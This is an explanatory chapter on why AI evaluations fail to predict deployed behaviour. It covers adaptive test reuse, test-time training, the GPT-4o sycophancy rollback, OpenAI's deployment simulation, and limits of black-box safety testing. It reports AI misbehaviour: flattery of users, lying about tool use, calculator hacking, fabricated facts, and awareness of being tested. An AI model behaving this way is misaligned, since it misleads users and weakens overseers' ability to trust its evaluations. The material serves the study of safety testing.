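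The chance that at least one of the 1,000 estimates is off by more than t is at most 1,000 times the chance for a single estimate. Setting 1,000 × 2·exp(−2nt²) equal to 5% gives a margin of t = √(ln 40,000 / (2n)), or about 2.3 points. The margin grows slowly with the number of versions because it depends only on the logarithm of that number. A million versions would raise it to 3.0 points.

The calculation requires a list of versions that nobody changes after seeing a score. In practice, developers use the scores to design the next version, which can make the test score much less accurate. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 filters that guess at random on 10,000 messages, half of them unwanted. Each filter has a true accuracy of 50%, but its measured accuracy will typically be off by about 0.4 percentage points. The developer reverses the answers of every filter that scored below 50%, then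 combines all 1,000 by majority vote. Each filter now has a tiny advantage on these 10,000 messages, and the advantages add up. The combined filter scores about 60% on the test but 50% on new messages.

The 2.3-point margin does not apply to the combined filter, because the filter's design depends on the test messages. A valid margin must account for every filter the developer could have ended up with. Each of the 1,000 scores led to one of two decisions, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible filters, and the margin grows to 19 points. This covers the ten-point error but is too wide to be useful.

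In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated a more ordinary workflow. Their analyst has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hold-out examples. Each example has 10,000 numerical attributes and a label set by a coin toss, so no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst keeps the attributes whose correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and is not too small in either, then builds a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations. Its measured accuracy on the hold-out set was over 63%.

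*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014), an earlier paper by the same group, compares how much test data the two situations require. For m measurements fixed in advance, the number of test examples needed grows with the logarithm of m. When each measurement may depend on earlier results, the number grows in proportion to m if the tester reports plain averages, but only with roughly the square root of m if the tester adds random noise to each answer.

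Noise helps because it hides almost everything about individual test messages, so a developer cannot tailor a filter to them. The proof uses differential privacy, a property of procedures whose output hardly changes when someone alters a single example. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) gives a simpler proof with tighter bounds and extends the results to more kinds of measurement.

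Another remedy is to reveal less. Suppose the tester reports only whether each version's hold-out error is close to its training error, and stops after ten failures. There are then about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences of answers instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the margin for 1,000 versions is 5.7 points, even if the developer designs each version after learning the previous one's result. The 2015 paper's Thresholdout algorithm combines both remedies. It returns the training score if the hold-out score is close to it, and otherwise returns the hold-out score with added noise. In the coin-toss experiment it prevented the overfitting, and when 20 attributes did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. Dwork and colleagues used less noise in the experiment than their proof requires, so the result supports the method but does not test the guarantee.

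Most developers do not try to exploit their test set, and the evidence on how much they overfit to it is mixed. Kaggle, a company that runs prediction competitions, scores entries on a reused test set during a contest and on fresh data at the end. Dwork and colleagues report that comparing the two scores frequently reveals significant overfitting. But when Benjamin Recht and others built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks in 2019, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points, while improvements on the old tests carried over to the new ones. They attribute the drop to slightly harder images rather than years of reuse. If that is right, a small shift between P and Q lowered accuracy more than thousands of evaluations on the same test data did. None of the remedies above protects against such a shift.

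### Test-time training

Test-time training tunes a system on the inputs it is about to answer. Those inputs have no labels, so the training task must supply its own. Yu Sun and others proposed such a task for image classifiers in 2020. Their network has a second output that predicts the rotation applied to an image, and the two outputs share most of their layers.

1. Rotate the new image by a quarter, half or three-quarter turn, so that the correct rotation is known.
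2. Take a few training steps that improve the prediction of the rotation. These steps also change the shared layers.
3. Classify the original image with the changed layers.
4. Restore the old weights, or keep the new ones for the next image.

A language model can do the same by learning to predict the words of its prompt. Some inputs also come with solved examples. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In 2024 Ekin Akyürek and others built a small training set from each puzzle by hiding one example's answer at a time and by rotating, mirroring and recolouring the grids. They trained a separate small set of additional weights for each puzzle. A model with 8 billion parameters solved 53% of the public validation puzzles, and the training raised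 accuracy up to sixfold. Combined with a method that writes programs, the system reached 61.9%, about the average human score. Later models have scored far higher on this first version of the benchmark.

A hold-out test can cover test-time training if the developers test the whole procedure, including the training steps, and not just the original weights. If the system restores its old weights after each question, it applies the same fixed procedure to every question. Its mistakes on 10,000 test questions are then independent again, and the 1.4-point margin holds for future questions from P. If the system keeps its changes, the weights used for question 5,000 depend on the previous 4,999 questions, and a test carried out before release measures only the starting weights.

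The same distinction applies to safety tests. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, found that such updates can weaken a language model's safety training even without harmful data, although the larger models they tested hardly changed.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) describes how the problem could grow if a model kept learning from its users. In its example, a coding assistant refuses to write malware, and some users object that they are security professionals. Most of them are telling the truth, so the assistant learns that objections usually come from legitimate users, and it refuses less and less often. The post adds that leading models did not yet learn continually at scale at the time.

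One of its proposals is a drift bound, which would require a new evaluation once a model has moved too far from its tested state. Its usefulness depends on how one measures the distance. A limit on how often the current and tested versions disagree on inputs from P also limits the rise in the error rate, as with the retuned message filter. Limiting how far the weights move does not do this by itself, because a small change in a few weights can alter many answers.

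### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers update most chatbots in separate versions and test each one before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail an update that passed its tests but failed in use. The update was to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

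OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The relative weight of the signals determines which kinds of response training favors. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

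For example, suppose the combined reward for a frank answer is 1.0 point higher than for a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4 points. With one or two of the changes, the frank answer still scores higher. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and training reinforces it. OpenAI published no such figures and called its explanation an early assessment, so the contribution of each change is unknown.

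Before release, results generally looked good both in the offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and in the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style, and nobody had formally asked them to look for sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the model, giving more weight to the users who had liked it than to the testers' concerns. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

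The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test drew on fresh users, so reuse of test data does not explain this failure. A larger test would only have measured more precisely whether people liked the responses, and training had just pushed the model towards responses people like. As with the sepsis model, the test measured the wrong quantity. OpenAI also says it relied too much on short-term feedback and did not account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, a user may rate a flattering reply highly and be worse off for it a month later.

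The inputs had also shifted. OpenAI notes that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Sycophancy matters more in a conversation about leaving a job than in one about a spreadsheet, so the same tendency to flatter did more harm under the new mix of conversations.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations. It also said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. It planned an early testing phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. These measures make it more likely that someone notices a known kind of problem, but they don't limit the size of a problem that nobody has thought to measure.

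### When an update changes its own inputs

A new version can also change what people send it. Spammers rewrite their messages after a filter improves, and a chatbot that gives comforting answers may attract people who want comfort. (OpenAI gave no evidence that its updates caused the growth in personal questions.) Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named this effect in "Performative Prediction" (2020). Their model treats the deployment distribution Q as a function of the system's parameters, so every retuning produces a new Q.

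Suppose a property website publishes price estimates that sellers take into account, so that a certain type of house sells on average for $100,000 plus half the published estimate. If the site publishes $160,000, the houses sell for $180,000 on average. The site retrains on those sales and publishes $180,000, and the next houses sell for $190,000 on average. Each round of retraining halves the remaining gap, and the estimates approach $200,000, where the estimate equals the average price. If sellers instead added $1.10 for each extra dollar in the estimate, the gap would grow by 10% every round and the estimates would never settle.

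Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for settling. Let ε be the distance that Q moves per unit of change in the parameters. Let γ measure how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β how strongly its slope responds to a change in the data. Repeated retraining converges to a stable point if

ε < γ/β,

and each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. In the house-price example with squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1.

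At a stable point, a system brings about the same inputs it was trained on, so a hold-out test on recent data is valid again for the next period. Before that, each release changes the inputs and so invalidates the test that justified it. A stable system isn't necessarily a good one, because a different system might attract inputs on which it would make fewer mistakes. The theorem also requires a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The losses used to train neural networks lack this property, so a chatbot developer can't use the theorem to predict whether repeated updates will reach a stable point.

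### Certifying a region of weights

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) limit an update in advance by looking for a region around the current weights where every model still meets a required accuracy on the old task. Developers can then train on any data by any method, as long as the weights stay in that region. In practice, the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight.

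1. Start from a trained model and set a requirement, such as an error rate of at most 7% on the old task.
2. For each held-out example, calculate the lowest score that any model in the box could give the correct answer and the highest it could give the others. If the correct answer still wins, the example is certified.
3. Enlarge the box for as long as enough examples remain certified.
4. During later training, move any weight that leaves its interval back to the nearest limit.

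Suppose a simple filter blocks a message if the weights of its words add up to more than zero. The words in a three-word message have weights of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.2, which add up to 0.9. If each weight can change by up to 0.2, the sum cannot fall below 0.3, so the message is certified to stay blocked. If each can change by up to 0.4, the sum could fall to −0.3, and the certificate no longer holds.

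The statistical margin is no wider for the infinitely many models in the box than for a single model. Whether an example is certified depends on the box and not on the update someone later chooses, so the share of certified examples is the only number to estimate. If 5% of 10,000 held-out examples are uncertified, then with 95% confidence every model in the box has an error rate under P of at most 6.2%. This also removes the problem of adaptive design, because developers can look at as many scores as they like while choosing among models in the box. The held-out examples must not be used to choose the box. If ten candidate boxes are tested on the same examples, the margin rises from 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points.

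The certificate therefore covers new inputs only if they come from the old distribution. It does not cover the task the developers are updating the model for, and a filter certified on last year's mix of messages may still fail when unusual ones grow to 20% of traffic. The certificate also preserves only behavior that someone has measured. For GPT-4o, OpenAI would have needed a numerical test of sycophancy before it could certify a region with low sycophancy.

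A safe region may leave little room to learn. In one experiment, a network learned two handwritten digits, then two more, while its weights stayed in the box. Its average accuracy on the second pair was 20%. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers froze 82.5% of the network's weights, using a sample of the second task to choose which ones. Each additional task adds another box, and the weights must stay where all the boxes overlap. Eventually, there may be no overlap left.

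The calculated worst-case scores also become more pessimistic with every layer, so the early layers of deep networks end up almost frozen. For large language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified only a single final layer on top of a frozen model. They trained it to recognise hate speech in one collection of comments and then updated it on five others. The certificates guaranteed a useful level of accuracy on the first collection, while sometimes slightly reducing accuracy on the new ones. A certificate like this could support the change plans that medical regulators accept, although nobody has yet produced one for all the weights of a large model.

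### Fixed weights and a changing memory

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's prompt instead of its weights. The model is a guardrail, a language model that allows or refuses an AI agent's actions, such as sharing personal information. Acceptable actions differ between organisations, so users report the guardrail's mistakes as they occur. At the end of each day, a larger model turns the reports into at most three general rules. One rule was that sharing public information is appropriate even for professionals in confidential roles. When similar cases have opposite correct answers, the system also writes narrower rules for each answer. For each new case, the guardrail's prompt includes the most relevant rules.

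A general rule may rest on very few reports, so LiSA uses it only when a lower bound on its accuracy reaches 0.55. LiSA calculates this bound from the number of cases that support the rule and the number that contradict it. Given a uniform prior, the rule's true accuracy exceeds the bound with 95% probability. With s supporting cases and no contradictions, the bound is 0.05^(1/(s+1)), which is 0.22 after one case, 0.549 after four and 0.61 after five, so a rule with no contradictions needs five supporting cases.

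Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use on three benchmarks, with 50 or 60 cases a day. The table shows the final F1 score, averaged over allowed and refused cases, for different shares of mislabeled reports.

| Method | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed guardrail | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| General rules without the evidence threshold | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
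| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

The narrow rules accounted for most of LiSA's lead when all reports were correct. The evidence threshold mattered more when some reports were wrong. Without the threshold, LiSA's score with 20% of reports wrong fell to 0.854.

The formal result is much weaker than these scores. It limits the expected error rate of a rule in use to (1 − 0.55) + 0.05, or 50%, and it covers only the rule, not the decision the guardrail makes after reading it. Kim and colleagues say that they offer no end-to-end guarantee. Even the 50% limit is doubtful for new cases, because the initial count includes the reports from which the larger model wrote the rule. If five reports with the same correct answer arrive in one day, the rule can pass the threshold without being tested on any new case, which is another form of reusing test data.

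Keeping the weights fixed still has practical advantages. When no rule applies, the guardrail makes the same decision as in its original test, so the test result remains valid for those cases. An operator can also read a bad rule and delete it, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove one lesson from a network's weights. Evidence for the improvement comes only from simulations in which users reported every mistake at the end of the day.

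### Monitoring a model while it adapts

If the weights change with every batch of inputs, an operator can still try to detect when the model gets worse. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) combines adaptation on unlabelled inputs with an alarm for excessive error. Like the conformal martingales used for monitoring, this method controls the chance of a false alarm over the whole period.

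Because the new data has no labels, the monitor relies on the model's uncertainty. In outline, the operator first uses labelled old data to measure how often the model is uncertain but right. Suppose the rate is 3% on old messages, and the adapted filter is uncertain about 18% of new ones. If it is uncertain but right on at most 3% of the new messages too, it must be wrong on at least 15% of them, less a margin for sampling error. The monitor raises an alarm when this lower limit exceeds the error rate the operator will tolerate. Because the weights keep changing, the operator has to repeat the measurement on the old data as the model adapts.

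The assumption about the 3% concerns new inputs, and unlabelled data cannot confirm it. If the filter is less often confident on new messages but still answers correctly, the alarm may be false. A missed alarm is more dangerous. Some adaptation methods deliberately train a model to be confident about the inputs it receives, and if its confident answers are wrong, no alarm goes off.

The monitor also covers only inputs that the system has already processed. It can show that the error rate has been too high, but the absence of an alarm does not show that the rate is low, and it gives no bound on the error rate for the next batch. After an alarm, the operator can restore the tested weights, but users will already have received wrong answers.

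## Forecasting a chatbot's misbehaviour before release

OpenAI has tried to catch a chatbot's problems before release by running the new model on users' conversations with the old one and forecasting how often it will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called deployment simulation, and compares its forecasts with what happened after release. The researchers work at OpenAI and studied only its models, using conversations that outsiders cannot inspect.

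Most pre-release tests use prompts that testers wrote themselves or picked because they tend to cause misbehaviour. Testers can use such prompts to find out that a model will give harmful advice under pressure, but not whether it will do so once in a thousand ordinary conversations or once in a million.

### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps.

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
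2. Let the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and write a fixed grading prompt for every kind worth tracking.
4. Have another language model grade each reply. The share of replies it flags for a category is the forecast for that category.
5. After release, grade a sample of real replies with the same prompts and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked the old model to look up a train time. The candidate gets the same request, and if its reply falsely claims that it checked a timetable, the grader flags the reply as lying about tools. If the grader flags 20 out of 100,000 replies this way, the forecast rate is 20 per 100,000.

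Here, P is the distribution of conversations with the old model and Q is the distribution with the new model. The forecast is good only if P and Q are similar and the new model behaves in the simulation as it would in use. The grader can label a reply as soon as the new model writes it, which removes the usual shortage of labels. A developer who retunes the new model can therefore repeat the procedure on fresh conversations.

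However, the grader can be wrong. In the system card for a later model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced one score for hateful content to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. Comparing forecasts with outcomes does not reveal such errors, because the same grader produces both numbers. If it wrongly flags 10 replies in 100,000 before release and 10 in 100,000 afterwards, the forecast matches the outcome even though both are wrong.

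Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All used the "Thinking" versions of these models, which reason at length before they answer. The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those.

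Eleven of the 20 tracked categories of misbehaviour involve harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing facts.

### What the researchers registered, and when

To show that they had not fitted their analysis to the results, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4, along with three hypotheses.

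- The forecasts are more accurate than assuming that each category keeps the rate it had with the previous model.
- They are more accurate than estimates from Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. This comparison covers only the nine categories for which such prompts exist.
- No new kind of misalignment occurs in more than about 3 of 100,000 replies.

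The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the revised forecasts were made without knowledge of the results, but the model was already in use by then. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, simply calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered.

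After learning the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in their inputs. They had miscalculated the Challenging Prompts estimates, making that baseline look weaker than it was, and had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. Both mistakes had favoured deployment simulation. For each stage, the table gives the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the simulation as the one observed if neither method were better.

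| Forecasts | Compared with previous rates | Compared with Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| With mistakes corrected, outcomes known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts OpenAI made before release did not significantly beat either alternative. The corrected forecasts narrowly beat Challenging Prompts, but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the data.

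### Successes and failures

The most favourable result was in predicting whether a category's rate would rise or fall from one model to the next. Of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%), against 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. The cases were pooled from three releases, two of which the researchers analysed retrospectively.

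The two methods differed in five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of these concerned extremist content, where the Challenging Prompts had produced no failures from any of the models and so could not predict a direction of change. A random sample of ordinary conversations was more informative here than prompts chosen to be difficult.

For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. Developers can't know before a release which changes will be large, so those who rely on the simulation should expect accuracy closer to its overall record of 20 out of 27, compared with 16 for Challenging Prompts.

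Predicting the rates themselves was harder. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
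| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, which was too low by a factor of 21. Chance can't explain the gap, because the actual rate of 35 per 100,000 would have produced about 70 cases in a simulation of 200,000 conversations, while the forecast corresponds to three or four.

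Across all three releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because some categories stay a hundred times more common than others from release to release. GPT-5.2's rates correlated with GPT-5.4's actual rates almost as well as the forecasts did (about 0.87, compared with about 0.88).

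This is also why the first hypothesis failed. The simulation was more accurate than the old rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It beat the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9, because the old rate was already a good forecast in those categories and the simulation added its own errors.

The choice of score mattered too. For a forecast rate p, and k flagged replies out of N, the registered score was

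−[k·ln p + (N − k)·ln(1 − p)] / N,

with lower values better. It gives common behaviours far more weight. Forecasting 127 instead of 322 for fabricated facts costs about 40 times as much as forecasting 1.3 instead of 4.6 for extremism, although the second forecast was further off in relative terms and extremist content may do more harm. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favoured the simulation.

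To test the third hypothesis, the researchers ran an automated audit of about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4. A behaviour that occurs in 2.86 of 100,000 replies would appear about 20 times in such a sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new. This supports the hypothesis only if the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs ten times or more, and the evidence for that is thin. The researchers showed afterwards that an audit of simulated replies would have found calculator hacking, a behaviour new with GPT-5.1, before release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so the audit may still miss rarer behaviours. Even so, the audit has the advantage that nobody has to name the problem in advance, whereas none of the tests of the GPT-4o update measured flattery.

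### Changed conversations or an unfaithful simulation

A forecast can fail because people talk to the new model differently, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model will run. Williams and colleagues separated the two by adding a simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations that people had had with GPT-5.4 itself. This gives three rates for each category:

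- F, the forecast, from GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.2's conversations
- M, from GPT-5.4 answering its own conversations in the simulation
- A, the actual rate in use.

F and M come from the same simulation, so any difference between them is due to the conversations. M and A come from the same kind of conversation, so any difference between them is due to the simulation. The overall ratio, A/F, is the product (A/M) × (M/F).

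The simulation caused most of the large errors. If it had been perfectly faithful, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, A/F was 21, so the simulation must have accounted for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed this.

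That is encouraging, because engineers can fix a simulation but can't control what users type. But the finding comes from successive versions of one product, whose users had little reason to change their habits. The shift between P and Q could be much larger for a model that has new tools or attracts a new kind of user.

Rates also varied while a single model was in use, and in the typical category this week-to-week variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions during this time, which may explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from several months, but conclude that using only the most recent ones may be better.

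A developer can do part of this check before release by having the old model answer its own conversations in the simulation and comparing the result with its known rates of misbehaviour. A mismatch would show that the simulation is unfaithful. Even if the rates match, the new model may still respond to the simulated conditions differently from the old one.

### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

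If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways.

A separate copy of the model classified complete transcripts as coming from either a test or real use. For each conventional evaluation, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts as tests, mostly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. The mislabelled real conversations often came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

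Another monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, that is, whether it behaves as its developers intend. Such statements appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of conventional alignment tests. The third measure was broader and covered any reasoning about how the model was being overseen or scored, with rates of 0.12% in real use and 62% to 76% in the alignment tests. On all three measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

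These results make it unlikely that GPT-5.2 generally behaved well in the simulation because it had noticed the test. They do not cover every way of noticing, because in this experiment GPT-5.2 continued its own old conversations. A candidate has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might recognise that the style is not its own. One reply in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that failing tools and unexpectedly changed files lead models to mention tests, in real use as well as in simulation.

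The problem is more pressing with newer models. Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found higher rates of test awareness in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Transformer reported that Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

### Agents and public data

Replaying the work of an agent that edits files and calls other software is harder. The original files and services have changed since, and an untested model acting on live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. This second model could consult the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of earlier tool responses, and it had read-only access to network services.

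They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A third model was shown a real and a simulated continuation side by side and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of cases when the simulation was made without the extra information, and in 49.5% when it was made with all of it. Random guessing would give 50%. The consultancy Futurum Group, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the company later simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which set off about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has shown how well such forecasts match rates after release for chat, but not yet for agents.

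Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's traffic. To test how well they could forecast without it, Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models had the lower rate in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

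Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which the grader needs to recognise some kinds of dishonesty. Without it, the average error for those kinds was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, a difference that could be due to chance, so an outside auditor could still get a rough idea of which failures are common. But WildChat's users talked to earlier versions of ChatGPT, so their conversations may be a poorer guide to other companies' models.

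### What zero cases allow one to claim

Suppose the grader checks 100,000 simulated replies for a certain behaviour and finds none. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of finding no cases in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). This chance falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. With 95% confidence, therefore,

p ≤ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 100,000 replies, the limit is 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a chatbot that writes 10 million replies a day would show the behaviour about 300 times a day, and a test of 100,000 replies would still have a 5% chance of missing it.

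The limit rises if the grader overlooks cases. A grader that catches only half of them effectively halves the sample, so the limit becomes 6 in 100,000. The limit also rises if a tester finds no cases in any of 20 categories and wants 95% confidence in all 20 limits at once. The tester must then allow each limit only a 0.25% chance of failing, which raises it to 6 in 100,000 because ln 400 is about 6.

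Measuring very rare behaviours requires very large samples. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have a 90% chance of missing it, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require 30 million. They suggest deliberately sampling more of the kinds of conversation that tend to go wrong and correcting the result by importance weighting. This requires some idea of which kinds those are, which is why OpenAI presents the method as a supplement to adversarial testing.

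### A safe and an unsafe model with the same test results

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) asks how wrong a tester's estimate of the failure rate in deployment can be when a model fails only on certain inputs, called triggers, that are rare in tests but common in deployment. The tester sees the model's outputs but not its inner workings.

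A trigger need not involve deception. In one of Srivastava's examples, someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip buys a self-driving car whose test data contain almost no snow.

Let ε be the probability that a single test contains a trigger, and δ the probability that an input in use contains one. Suppose a safe model never fails, and an unsafe model gives the same outputs except on inputs that contain a trigger, where it always fails. In use, the safe model's failure rate is 0 and the unsafe model's is δ. The tester runs n random tests and then has to estimate the failure rate in use.

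1. The chance that none of the n tests contains a trigger is (1 − ε)ⁿ.
2. In that case both models give identical outputs, so the tester arrives at the same estimate for both.
3. An estimate below δ/2 is off by more than δ/2 for the unsafe model, and any other estimate is off by at least δ/2 for the safe one. The tester is therefore off by at least δ/2 for one of the two.
4. If a coin toss decides which model the tester gets, the chance of being off by that much is at least ½·(1 − ε)ⁿ.

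Multiplying this chance by δ/2 gives the lower bound. For at least one of the two models,

expected error ≥ (δL/4)·(1 − ε)ⁿ.

L is the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs. It is 1 here, because the unsafe model always fails on triggers and never otherwise.

Suppose that a trigger appears in one in 100,000 tests but in 10% of use, and the tester runs 10,000 tests. The chance that the trigger appears in none of them is 0.99999^10,000, or 90.5%. The bound is 0.1/4 × 0.905 = 0.0226, so the tester's expected error is at least 2.26 percentage points for one of the models.

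The true position is about twice as bad. Whatever estimate the tester gives, its distances from 0% and 10% add up to at least 10 points, so the average error over the two models is at least 5 × 0.905, or 4.5 points. Someone who ran no tests and always answered "5%" would be off by 5 points. The tester has therefore learned almost nothing from the 10,000 tests about whether the failure rate in use is 0% or 10%.

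The rule of three still holds in this example. With no failures in 10,000 tests, it gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate under the test distribution, and the unsafe model's rate there is 0.001%. That limit doesn't apply to deployment, where the rate is 10,000 times higher.

Srivastava's bound does eventually tighten with more tests, falling to 0.9 points with 100,000 and 0.12 points with 300,000. It also takes about 300,000 tests, or (ln 20)/ε, to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one trigger.

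Srivastava's bound is weaker for testers who choose each question based on earlier answers. To prevent any strategy from finding the triggers faster than chance, Srivastava scatters them at random over all possible inputs. Triggers scattered this way are on average as rare in use as in testing, so the bound shrinks to (εL/4)·(1 − nε), about 0.0002 percentage points in the example. The paper's online abstract claims a much larger bound, proportional to δ, but the paper does not prove it. The strong result therefore applies only to testers who draw their questions at random, as deployment simulation does.

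### What a certificate needs besides tests

Liu, in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, makes a similar argument about agents, whose behaviour depends on everything that has happened so far in a task. An unsafe agent can behave like a safe one in every situation the tests can reach and fail in situations they cannot, so the two produce the same test records however many tests there are. If each test run has a small probability ε of reaching the dangerous situations, detecting the unsafe agent reliably takes a number of runs proportional to 1/ε.

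If every test of a coding agent ends after 50 steps, but the danger begins when the agent has worked for 500 steps and found a password, no number of those tests can show what it will do with the password. OpenAI met a milder form of this problem in 2026, when it let some of its staff use a model that works on one task for a long time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned.

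Liu concludes that behavioural tests help find faults and estimate risk under the conditions tested. They can certify a system's safety in deployment only when combined with what Liu calls bridge assumptions, which connect the tested situations to the real ones. The impossibility results for domain adaptation led to the same conclusion.

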